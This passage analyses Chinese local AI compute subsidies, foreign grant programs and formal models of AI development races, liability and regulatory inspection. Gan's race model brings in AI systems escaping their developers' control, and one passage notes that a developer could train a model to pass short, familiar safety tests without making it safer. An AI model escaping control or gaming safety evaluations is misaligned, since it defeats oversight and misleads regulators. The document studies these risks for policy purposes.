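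Free models also save developers money. Chinese laboratories build on one another's public releases, so each can skip some work and needs fewer engineers. This weakens the concern that a crowded field leaves each developer with too few resources. Each developer still needs paying customers, though, and shared methods make them harder to keep.

Z.ai had revenue of $106 million in 2025, yet its market value at times passed $127 billion in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune. TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* reports that Z.ai's shares fell 28% and MiniMax's fell 16% on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and that Z.ai's soon fell another 20%. A competitor's launch could therefore disrupt the plans of a developer that relies on selling shares to fund its next model.

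There are good signs that the number of leading developers is shrinking. Chinese state media describe a move from a "Hundred Model War" to a top five, and Kotasthane and colleagues expect the market to settle at between five and eight large companies. They add that American export controls may speed this up by making training more expensive for firms that can't get the best chips. Developers can drop out without going bankrupt. 01.AI, once a prominent developer, is now close to an application provider. Qian reports that it mainly uses DeepSeek's models to help other companies with their work.

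Yet filings rose faster in 2026 than ever before. Both trends can be true if there are fewer leading developers but more small developers and specialized services. The register can't confirm this because it doesn't remove firms that leave, but the pattern would fit what vouchers can pay for. It would also mean that a shakeout among well-known companies does little to shorten the regulator's list.

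### Fewer recipients, larger grants

India, South Korea, Japan and the European Union also pay for AI models, but they choose the recipients through national or EU-wide competitions. In 2024, India approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for its IndiaAI Mission. Part of this subsidizes computing for chosen developers. By September 2025, the government had picked 12 organizations from more than 500 proposals, including the start-up Sarvam AI and a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

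In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants and planned to eliminate some at regular reviews until two remained in 2027. The first review, in January 2026, removed the teams led by the internet company Naver and the game developer NCSoft, but the ministry then reopened a place for a newcomer. The budget was about 530 billion won ($380 million). If split evenly among five teams, that would be about $76 million each over the life of the program, more than 50 times Shenzhen's yearly maximum. Several of the original teams belonged to large companies that were already building models, so the program probably added few developers.

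Japan's GENIAC program, which helps pay for computing, supported 10 projects in its first round in 2024, 20 in the second and 24 in the third. Some of the projects train specialized models, and the same organization can receive support more than once, so the 54 projects do not represent 54 new developers.

The European Union's Large AI Grand Challenge chose only four winners from 94 proposals in 2024. They shared 1 million euros and 8 million hours of computing on the EU's supercomputers. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for chips rented by Chinese developers, each winner's 2 million hours would be worth $3 million to $6 million. The true value may be lower, since the supercomputers use different and partly older chips. Each award was worth more than most Chinese vouchers, and the winners did not have to match it with their own spending.

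### Whether the money depends on safety work

None of these four programs is known to tie its grants to a set amount of safety work. The Korean contest sought models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, and strongly favored homegrown models. The European prize expected winners to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Individual grant agreements may require more, and developers in the EU must obey its AI Act whoever pays for their computing. But governments that pick only four or five winners have strong leverage to demand safety tests, and these governments mostly used it for other demands.

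Some of China's local schemes come closer to a safety condition in that they reward registration. Zhuhai's draft would raise a firm's voucher from 50% to 60% of its computing bill if the firm had a filed generative AI service or algorithm. On a bill of 10 million yuan, filing would be worth an extra 1 million yuan. Model vouchers also reward registration, because buyers can spend them only on registered models. Shenzhen's vouchers cover up to 30% of the cost, under rules from the Shenzhen Industry and Information Technology Bureau. The rewards that cities pay for each filing have a similar effect.

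These payments give small developers a reason to file, which should make them easier to oversee, but more filings also mean more work for the regulator. Filing is also a weak measure of safety work in general. A service has to pass a security assessment first, but Qian describes a system designed mainly to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability. A model could pass the assessment and still be good at helping someone break into a computer network.

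The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's ethics and safety clause covers both the developers that receive compute vouchers and the data centers that redeem them, but it only requires the data centers to follow existing laws.

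## Formal models of racing developers

Since vouchers rarely require safety work, a subsidized developer's spending on safety depends largely on its own incentives. Researchers have studied these incentives with mathematical models of developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each model specifies the competitors, their options, and what they stand to gain or lose. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs.

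None of the models below is based on data about subsidized start-ups, and their results differ on whether extra developers make a race more dangerous. Much of the difference is due to who can cause a disaster in each model and how much a developer gains by neglecting safety when it has many rivals.

### Who can cause the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It was published as a journal article in 2016, and many later models build on it. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.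 A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. Here e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all teams have the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins. It wins with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives:

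s = μ/(en)

probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it has less to fear from its own carelessness. Halving the enmity e reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the number of teams n, because the formula contains only their product.

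If every team can see the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and the size of its lead over the runner-up determines how careful it can be and still win. Adding teams tends to shrink that lead because, in this model, each team is as likely as any other to end up near the top. With μ and e at 1 again, the chance of disaster rises from 67% for two teams to 83% for five. But a start-up that used a voucher to enter the race in fortieth place would not change the lead, so the leader would be just as careful.

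Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, where skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ at 1 and the same e, the chance of disaster instead rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

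Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses its best response to the others, though people playing the simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also seemed to react to their position and their opponent's behavior. Armstrong's model also leaves out money. Its teams skimp on safety to win, so a rich team would skimp as readily as a poor one.

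*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Two is the worst case, and each additional competitor makes the race safer. Players in this model choose how loosely to restrain their technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in the later competition, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. The player with the loosest restraints alone determines whether the group crosses the threshold, so nobody gains by being more careful than that player. All players therefore end up with the same restraints, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose those are.

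Suppose that the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and that a player whose technology is 5% stronger beats a single rival about four times in five. Polborn's formula then gives a probability of catastrophe of 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be completely reckless, since one player's restraint is useless if the others show none.

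The two models differ in how the expected harm and benefit of carelessness change as the field grows. In the first version of Armstrong's race, a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, so the expected harm shrinks with each new rival while the benefit stays the same. In Polborn's model, any player can cause the catastrophe, whether it wins or loses, so most of the expected harm remains however many rivals there are. The benefit shrinks instead, because being slightly stronger rarely decides a contest among ten players.

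Neither assumption fits small subsidized developers very well. Polborn is right that a losing developer can do harm, for instance by releasing a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. But Polborn treats ten equally lax developers as no more dangerous than one. That makes sense when the danger depends on a single physical threshold, as with early nuclear scientists' fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. It makes less sense for accidents and security failures, because each additional developer adds another chance of a mistake.

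### What cheaper compute does to safety

The most common local subsidy lowers the price of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how that price affects safety. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Two equations describe what it gets in return:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, X_p is the compute spent on performance, and X_s is the compute spent on safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponents α and β, called elasticities, describe how much extra compute raises safety and performance, respectively. At β = 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. The tradeoff parameter, θ, describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

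The quantity s is the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is the product of their probabilities of avoiding one, which for two developers at 80% is 64%. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one. All developers pay for their compute in either case.

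Cheaper compute lets a developer buy more for both purposes, but the two purchases pull safety in opposite directions. Substituting the first equation into the second shows this:

s = (A/B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Growth therefore makes the system less safe when θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose both elasticities are 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84. If θ is 0.5, it multiplies them by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. For two developers that each start with an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 64% to 59% when θ is 1.5 and rises to 68% when θ is 0.5.

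Developers might not expand both kinds of compute in proportion, so this calculation does not show what they would choose. Jensen and colleagues solved for the equilibrium by computer and found the same threshold. When developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this for many combinations of values, mostly with two developers, but did not prove it in general.

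The conclusions then depend on the value assumed for θ. It could be low or even negative in markets where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Bai and others in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size, and take this as a hint that safety may keep up. But helping a model refuse rude requests may be much easier than keeping a very capable one under control, so θ could vary by type of danger.

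Several of their examples give a developer compute at half price, the discount that Shenzhen offers established firms. But Shenzhen caps its vouchers, and a developer that has reached the cap pays full price for additional compute. For that developer the voucher is a lump sum, which wouldn't change any decision in the model because developers there can already buy as much compute as they find worthwhile. The voucher lowers the price of additional compute only for developers below the cap, most of which are small.

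A subsidy to one developer works differently from a subsidy to all. As the favored developer's compute gets cheaper, safety at first tends to fall, at least if θ is not too low. But if the subsidy is large enough, rivals practically cannot compete, and the favored developer can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%. This result assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that wants the most capable system possible for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

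Choosing whom to subsidize is hard when the subsidy is moderate. If θ is fairly high, it is better to subsidize the more productive of two developers than the weaker one, because a larger lead reduces the competitive pressure on the leader. If θ is higher still, the safest policy is to subsidize nobody. Subsidizing the developer that fears a disaster more can also backfire, since its less cautious rival may neglect safety to keep up.

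City vouchers resemble the general price cut. South Korea's plan to narrow five national teams to two is closer to backing a single winner, but its grants are far too small to drive the world's leading developers out of the race. The plan therefore falls into the middle range, where Jensen and colleagues found that subsidies could easily do harm.

Their model also fixes the number of developers, which subsidies for new firms are meant to change. If a third developer joined two others and each had an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that none caused one would fall from 64% to 51%. This calculation ignores how the newcomer would probably change what the other two did, but it suggests that entry could matter more than the price of compute.

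### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to the claim that a crowded field leaves each developer with too few resources. Firms in their model race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, a larger part of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

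Polborn co-wrote two models that reach opposite results about the effect of the number of developers. One difference is that restraint in the earlier model only reduces a developer's competitive strength, while safety in the newer one uses resources that could have gone to speed. The newer assumption is more realistic for developers that are short of engineers and compute.

In the new model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, even allowing for the risk of catastrophe, only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

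Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety also depends on whether the number of competitors exceeds the critical size. The money can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because each firm has room to pursue both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are too many. A generous subsidy could therefore improve safety among three developers and worsen it among thirty. It is hard to say whether China has too many developers, because the answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that. Most voucher recipients also have no realistic chance of being first to AGI.

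This model also fits subsidies imperfectly because it divides a fixed pool among more firms, whereas a government that funds new developers adds to the pool. If the market is past its critical size, the additional firms and the additional money both increase the risk, but in a smaller market the money could offset some of the damage from the additional firms.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris. The economists also see a case for a government running its own AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could be a safer route to AGI, and its caution would encourage private competitors to slow down as well. Like a start-up voucher, it adds a developer to the field, but it is expected to have the opposite effect because the new developer is committed to caution, which a voucher with no safety conditions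 does not require.

### Two, three or four frontier developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a quantitative model of leading developers racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its compute into safety research and decides how to split the rest between improving its models and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every developer's payoff.

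A developer weighs these against each other by asking how much safety another month would buy. The smallest reduction in risk for which it would accept the delay is its hurdle. The higher the hurdle, the harder it races. Gan derives this formula for N identical developers:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term contains r, the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much developers lose by waiting. The model multiplies r by N, the number of developers, because each developer counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second term represents the incentive to win the prize, which depends on how much arriving early improves a developer's odds (κ), the number of rivals it could beat (N − 1), and the prize's share of the developers' total potential gain (π).

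| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute used to improve models | Length of race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The result is the same with five developers as with four because 5% of each developer's compute is reserved for safety, which limits the share it can put into improving models to 95%. The common rule in the last row sets the same pace for all developers. This removes most of the risk because hurrying then gives no developer a lead over the others.

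The values in the row for three racing developers are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three developers would choose to spend half their compute on improving models. The figures for two and four developers follow from those choices. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, three racing developers still face a much higher risk than under a common rule (25% against 3.8%).

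The size of the reward for being first matters about as much as the number of developers. With three developers, halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49%, slightly below the 53% for two developers with the original κ.

Gan's baseline also makes the strong assumption that four developers moving at a given pace create the same total hazard as three. Each of the four is therefore responsible for a smaller share and has less reason to hold back. The baseline also gives each newcomer as much compute as the others, which doesn't describe a fixed pool divided among more developers or a start-up that rents its chips with a voucher.

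As an alternative, Gan holds the hazard of each developer's system fixed, so each added system adds danger. Under this assumption, the formula gives hurdles of about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, adding developers need not make each one race harder, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what they all stand to gain. Total risk still rises with every addition from one developer to five. Gan calculated these results for particular values and does not claim that they always hold.

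One developer's restraint reduces risk less in this model than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' case for a cautious public project might suggest. If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's very slow pace, the other two still put 35% of their compute into improving models, and the risk falls only to 57%. Extra safety work has a similarly limited effect. If all three raise their safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, they also race faster, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

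Developers might restrain themselves if they thought the danger was great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose risk of disaster grows as their capabilities get further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, firms can keep racing forever. At intermediate levels, they may either race or pace themselves. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing no longer is. Faster progress in safety research also favors pacing, so public money for that research could encourage restraint as well as improve safety directly. This restraint depends on firms seeing the danger clearly, and a small developer that regards its model as harmless would have little reason to slow down.

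### Publishing everything

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its findings about capabilities as soon as it made them. All developers would then share one frontier and none could get ahead, so hurrying would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, and the developer would have to weigh all the danger it added against its own gain from arriving sooner. Both reasons for racing would disappear, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there were.

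This offers some reassurance about China, where many developers release open-weight models and build on one another's work. But their openness falls well short of Gan's ideal. A developer can gain a head start by waiting months to release a finished model, and it can keep its best research private. Gan adds that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the formal model leaves out.

The danger in Gan's model is that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and escape control. The model omits misuse by people who download AI systems, which publication could increase. It also assumes a fixed number of developers, although free AI models and published methods make it cheaper to become one. Publication could therefore weaken the pressure on each developer while increasing the number of developers.

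### When competition encourages caution

The races above reward speed, but a firm can also benefit from letting a rival go first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each have a new AI system and two periods in which to release it. A firm that releases early wins a larger share of the market. Its release also reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one in the second period. A firm that waits can test its system privately, though imperfectly, and can learn from its rival's release because the two systems have related risks.

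Competition can speed up or delay these firms' releases. When the chance that a system is unsafe is fairly low, both may release too early because each fears losing customers. As that chance rises, the firms may instead hold back, hoping the other will run the experiment. When it is very high, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference. Choi and colleagues call the middle case "insufficient entry", meaning fewer early releases than would maximize the firms' joint profit. The delay may still be good for the public, because if an accident would greatly harm society, the best outcome in their model is usually for both firms to wait.

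Early release becomes more likely as the two systems become more alike. Similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, and a firm gains most from a head start when its rival's system is also safe, because otherwise it has no rival to take customers from. Many subsidized developers retrain the same few open-weight models, so they could be especially prone to rush, but they could also learn a lot from one another's accidents. The model has only two firms, so it can't show whether more firms would make rushing more common. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system, but a firm can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

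Customers and fines can give firms a further reason to be careful. Tsoy finds that competing application providers spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit, which is good evidence, at least in theory, that competition need not erode safety. But Tsoy compares competing providers with the same providers acting together, so the finding doesn't mean that ten competitors are each safer than two.

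In fact, each provider's own safety target falls as competitors are added. Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of data a provider uses to train its system to behave safely, and gives this formula for the target:

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b is the cost of accidents before any safety training, λ is the price of safety data, β is how quickly more data prevents accidents, and A is how much a provider's profit rises when its costs fall. With more competitors, each provider sells less, so A is smaller and preventing accidents saves it less money. If products are moderately similar and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the target is about 17% lower with five providers than with two, and about a third lower with ten.

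Tsoy's model formalizes the fixed-cost argument. Of the models considered here, it most directly supports the idea that a crowded market reduces each firm's safety work, though only for everyday failures.

The developer that supplies these providers has the opposite incentive. One improvement to its model benefits all its customers, so it invests more in safety as their number grows. Adding providers can therefore lower the combined level of safety at first and raise it later, once the developer does most of the safety work. Subsidies that attract more application providers to a well-resourced developer could be better for safety than subsidies that help each provider train its own model.

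A government could also subsidize safety work directly. In Tsoy's model, a lower price for safety data leads providers to use more of it, as long as they are doing some safety training of their own. A general compute voucher doesn't target safety in this way, since the developer can spend the savings on performance. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce safety rules perfectly, and the main model keeps every provider in business, so it doesn't cover cases where inspectors rarely visit or a firm cannot afford to pay for the harm it causes.

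## Formal models of liability and inspection

Safety laws give a developer a financial reason to be careful because the people it harms may sue, or a regulator may find that it neglected safety work and fine it. Both threats are weaker against a developer with few assets, and the threat of a fine also weakens as the number of developers grows.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. They are "judgment-proof" because a court cannot make them pay in full. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, and the victims bear the other $70,000.

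In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much care to take. Care costs x and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If h is the harm from an accident and y is the firm's assets, then:

cost to society = x + p(x) × h

cost to the firm = x + p(x) × (y or h, whichever is smaller)

A firm with assets below the harm h takes too little care because it ignores the part of the harm it could not pay for. The poorer it is, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

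Suppose an accident with an AI model would cause $100 million of harm, and $1 million of testing would cut its probability from 5% to 2%. The testing would prevent $3 million of expected harm, three times its cost. But a developer with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so testing would reduce its expected losses by only $600,000, and it would skip the testing. A developer would need about $33 million in assets for the testing to cover its own cost.

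These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so testing removes its entire expected liability. The break-even point then falls to $20 million, because 5% of $20 million is $1 million. A negligence rule therefore deters some poorer developers from skipping testing, at least if courts can tell how much testing was reasonable.

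Judgment-proof firms also take on too many risky activities. If a developer with $5 million released the untested model, it would cause $5 million of expected harm but expect to pay only $250,000. It would gain from the release if it expected to earn more than $250,000.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which judgment-proof firms are instead too careful. Victims can no longer claim money that a firm has spent on precautions, so precautions are effectively cheaper for a firm that expects to lose everything in an accident. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this matters less when accidents are unlikely. With a 5% chance of an accident, a dollar of testing would still effectively cost about 95 cents.

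A start-up's owners can also lose more than its current assets, since bankruptcy would end their hopes of future profit. This should make a promising start-up more careful than its current assets alone would, but it has little effect on a firm with poor prospects.

Rich firms cannot always pay either. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Even the richest AI developers would be judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe. Large companies can also put risky work into subsidiaries with few assets, and Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites evidence that American firms have done so. Under the judgment-proof argument, the difference between rich and poor developers is therefore clearest for harms of moderate size.

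### Twenty inspections for a hundred developers

A regulator can fine a developer for neglecting safety work before anyone gets hurt. The standard theory of such penalties comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, which treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money, so the number of offenses depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth. A firm that cares only about money therefore complies when:

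chance of detection × penalty it can actually pay > cost of complying

Suppose a regulator can do 20 full inspections a year. Safety work costs each developer $2 million, and the fine for neglecting it is $15 million. The regulator picks developers to inspect at random, and an inspection always detects neglect.

| Developers | Chance of inspection | Expected penalty, rich developer | Expected penalty, developer with $5 million | Who complies |
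|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $15 million | $5 million | Both |
| 40 | 50% | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | Both |
| 100 | 20% | $3 million | $1 million | Rich only |
| 200 | 10% | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Neither |

With ten developers, the regulator can inspect every one, and even the poor developer, which has $5 million, does its safety work. With 100, a rich developer still does the work because it expects to pay $3 million if it doesn't. The poor developer expects to pay only $1 million, so it saves money by neglecting safety.

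The number of developers at which each kind breaks even is:

inspections × payable penalty ÷ cost of safety work

This gives a limit of 50 for developers with $5 million (20 × 5 ÷ 2) and 150 for rich ones (20 × 15 ÷ 2). Doubling the fine to $30 million would raise the limit for rich developers to 300 but leave the limit for poor ones at 50. In Becker's theory, a government can often save money by inspecting less and punishing more severely. Larger fines don't deter firms that already cannot pay the current one, so the regulator would need 40 inspections a year to deter 100 developers with $5 million each.

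The caseload causes the problem in this example, so the problem disappears if the regulator's staff grows along with the industry. The example also leaves out honesty, reputation and penalties other than fines. Heyes notes that statistical studies typically find some honest reporting even after removing the estimated effect of enforcement. Prison for responsible managers, or a ban on the firm's product, can deter people whose company has no money.

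A government can also require approval before release, as China's filing system does for public AI services. Shavell notes that direct safety regulation works on judgment-proof firms because they must take the required steps before they can operate. But if approval required a full inspection, a regulator with 100 developers to inspect and capacity for only 20 would have to make most of them wait or make its inspections less thorough.

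### Choosing whom to inspect

Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, show that it can be better for a regulator to concentrate inspections on one group of possible offenders than to spread them evenly. If all 100 developers had $5 million, random inspection would lead none of them to comply. If the regulator announced that it would limit its inspections to 40 of them, each of those would face a 50% chance of inspection and an expected penalty of $2.5 million, so all 40 would comply. The other 60 would know they were safe from inspection, but this matters little if they are the least dangerous.

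Ignoring developers that cannot cause much harm is therefore a good way to reduce a heavy caseload, provided the regulator can identify them. Small developers whose models could do only $1 million of damage may not even be judgment-proof. But a model's abilities may be unclear before anyone tests it, and a small developer that retrains a capable open-weight model can be more dangerous than its budget suggests.

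Another approach is to inspect firms according to their past records. Harrington proposed a model of this in 1988 to explain why firms seemed to obey environmental rules despite tiny expected fines. In Connecticut, for instance, there were 800 known violations in an average year, and regulators imposed penalties for only 21 of them, with an average of $221, according to Heyes. (Compliance may have been lower than it seemed. Heyes also cites a 1979 estimate that only 3% of sites officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.)

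In Harrington's model, the regulator puts firms in two groups. It rarely inspects the first group and often inspects the second, where fines are also higher. A first-group firm caught breaking the rules moves to the second group and can return only after an inspection finds it compliant. A firm in the second group therefore has an incentive to comply both to avoid a fine and to regain lighter treatment. Economists call the extra incentive "leverage".

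Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give an example in which compliance costs a firm 200 per period. Firms in the first group face a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while firms in the second face a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A firm that passes an inspection in the second group has a 90% chance of returning to the first. The expected fine in the second group is only 150, so a firm that considered one period at a time would never comply. But if the game has a 90% chance of continuing after each period, the long-run expected cost for a firm in the second group, by their formulas, is 1,500 if it never complies and about 877 if it complies until it returns to the first group.

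The firm goes back to breaking the rules once it returns to the first group. Over time it complies in about 31% of periods, while the regulator inspects it in about 29%. If the regulator inspected at that rate regardless of the firm's record, the firm would never comply, even with the higher fine of 300. Leverage therefore raises compliance considerably, but the firm still breaks the rules in most periods. The students who played this game in a laboratory also responded less sharply than the theory predicts.

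Leverage should work worst on firms that expect to close soon, because they gain little from lighter inspections in the future. In this example, a firm in the second group stops complying if it thinks its chance of surviving to the next period is below about 49%. That is a very low chance if a period is a year, so leverage could still work on many struggling start-ups. New developers pose a different problem because they have no record for the regulator to use.

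Raymond's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1999) finds that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs. Greenberg proposed adding a third group for habitual offenders, which firms could never leave. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes fail compliant firms by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

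A regulator can instead decide which firms to inspect by comparing them with one another. *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity* (Liu and Neilson, 2013) models a regulator that has a fixed number of inspections and targets the firms with the highest emissions. Each firm then has a reason to pollute less than its rivals. An AI regulator would need a comparable measure of danger, which is much harder to obtain than an emissions reading.

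Replacing 20 full inspections with 100 quick ones could encourage firms to hide violations. In Heyes's model, firms can spend money to make violations harder to find. More frequent inspections encourage them to do so, while more thorough ones encourage them to use technology that is easier to inspect. A developer could likewise train its AI model to do well on a short, familiar test without making it much safer.

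### Insurance and minimum capital

Compulsory insurance can make a poor firm pay for more of the risk it creates. In an example from Shavell's later article, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so their expected liability is only $1,000. Insurance that covers $500,000 would cost $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums. Without insurance, the same precaution would cut expected liability by only $100.

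Poor firms are unlikely to buy liability insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses they would otherwise leave their victims to bear. If insurance is compulsory, each new developer pays for some extra scrutiny through its premium, and that scrutiny could relieve an overloaded regulator.

Insurance can make firms less careful. If the insurer cannot observe how careful a developer is, a careful developer pays the same premium as a careless one, and the insurer covers the damage. Shavell notes that insurers can check safety equipment more easily than behavior. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a developer ran a test, but it would have more trouble judging whether the staff took the results seriously.

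A regulator can enforce a minimum capital requirement without observing how much care developers take. In the example with 100 developers, a firm needs $10 million in assets for a one-in-five chance of losing them to match the $2 million cost of safety work. A lower requirement might be enough if it reduced the number of developers. If a $5 million minimum excluded half of them, the remaining 50 would each face a 40% chance of inspection, and a firm with exactly $5 million would have an expected loss equal to the cost of safety work.

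A minimum asset requirement also shuts out useful firms. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million could exclude someone willing to pay for the expected damage. For this reason, the later article finds that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm a firm could cause. In AI, a minimum would also work against local subsidies, since a city would be paying start-ups to enter a market that the national regulator was keeping them out of.

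Courts can also hold other parties liable if they have money and some control over the firm. A city investment fund that owned a large share of a developer would then have good reason to insist on testing. An office that only issues compute vouchers has less influence over a developer, although it could make testing a condition of payment.

### Few developers or many

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) reports that unnamed AI safety researchers have argued that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. The inspection example supports this argument as long as the regulator's budget is fixed. Having few developers may also make it easier to establish who caused an accident. Heyes describes a model by Nowell and Shogren in which polluters spend money to shift blame onto one another, which leads to more illegal dumping. Developers that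 had each modified the same open-weight model could also spend money to shift blame onto one another after an accident.

Vipra and Korinek also set out the case against having few developers. Large profits would give those developers the means and motive to lobby, and could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. These profits could also pay for faster progress toward dangerous capabilities.

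Rich firms can also outspend a regulator in court. According to Heyes, William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. Suppose a rich developer in the inspection example could spend $3 million on lawyers to reduce its expected fine from $15 million to $6 million. Detection would then cost it $9 million. With 100 developers and a one-in-five chance of inspection, its expected cost would be $1.8 million, so it too would neglect its $2 million of safety work. With ten developers, it would still comply because it would be certain to face the $9 million cost.

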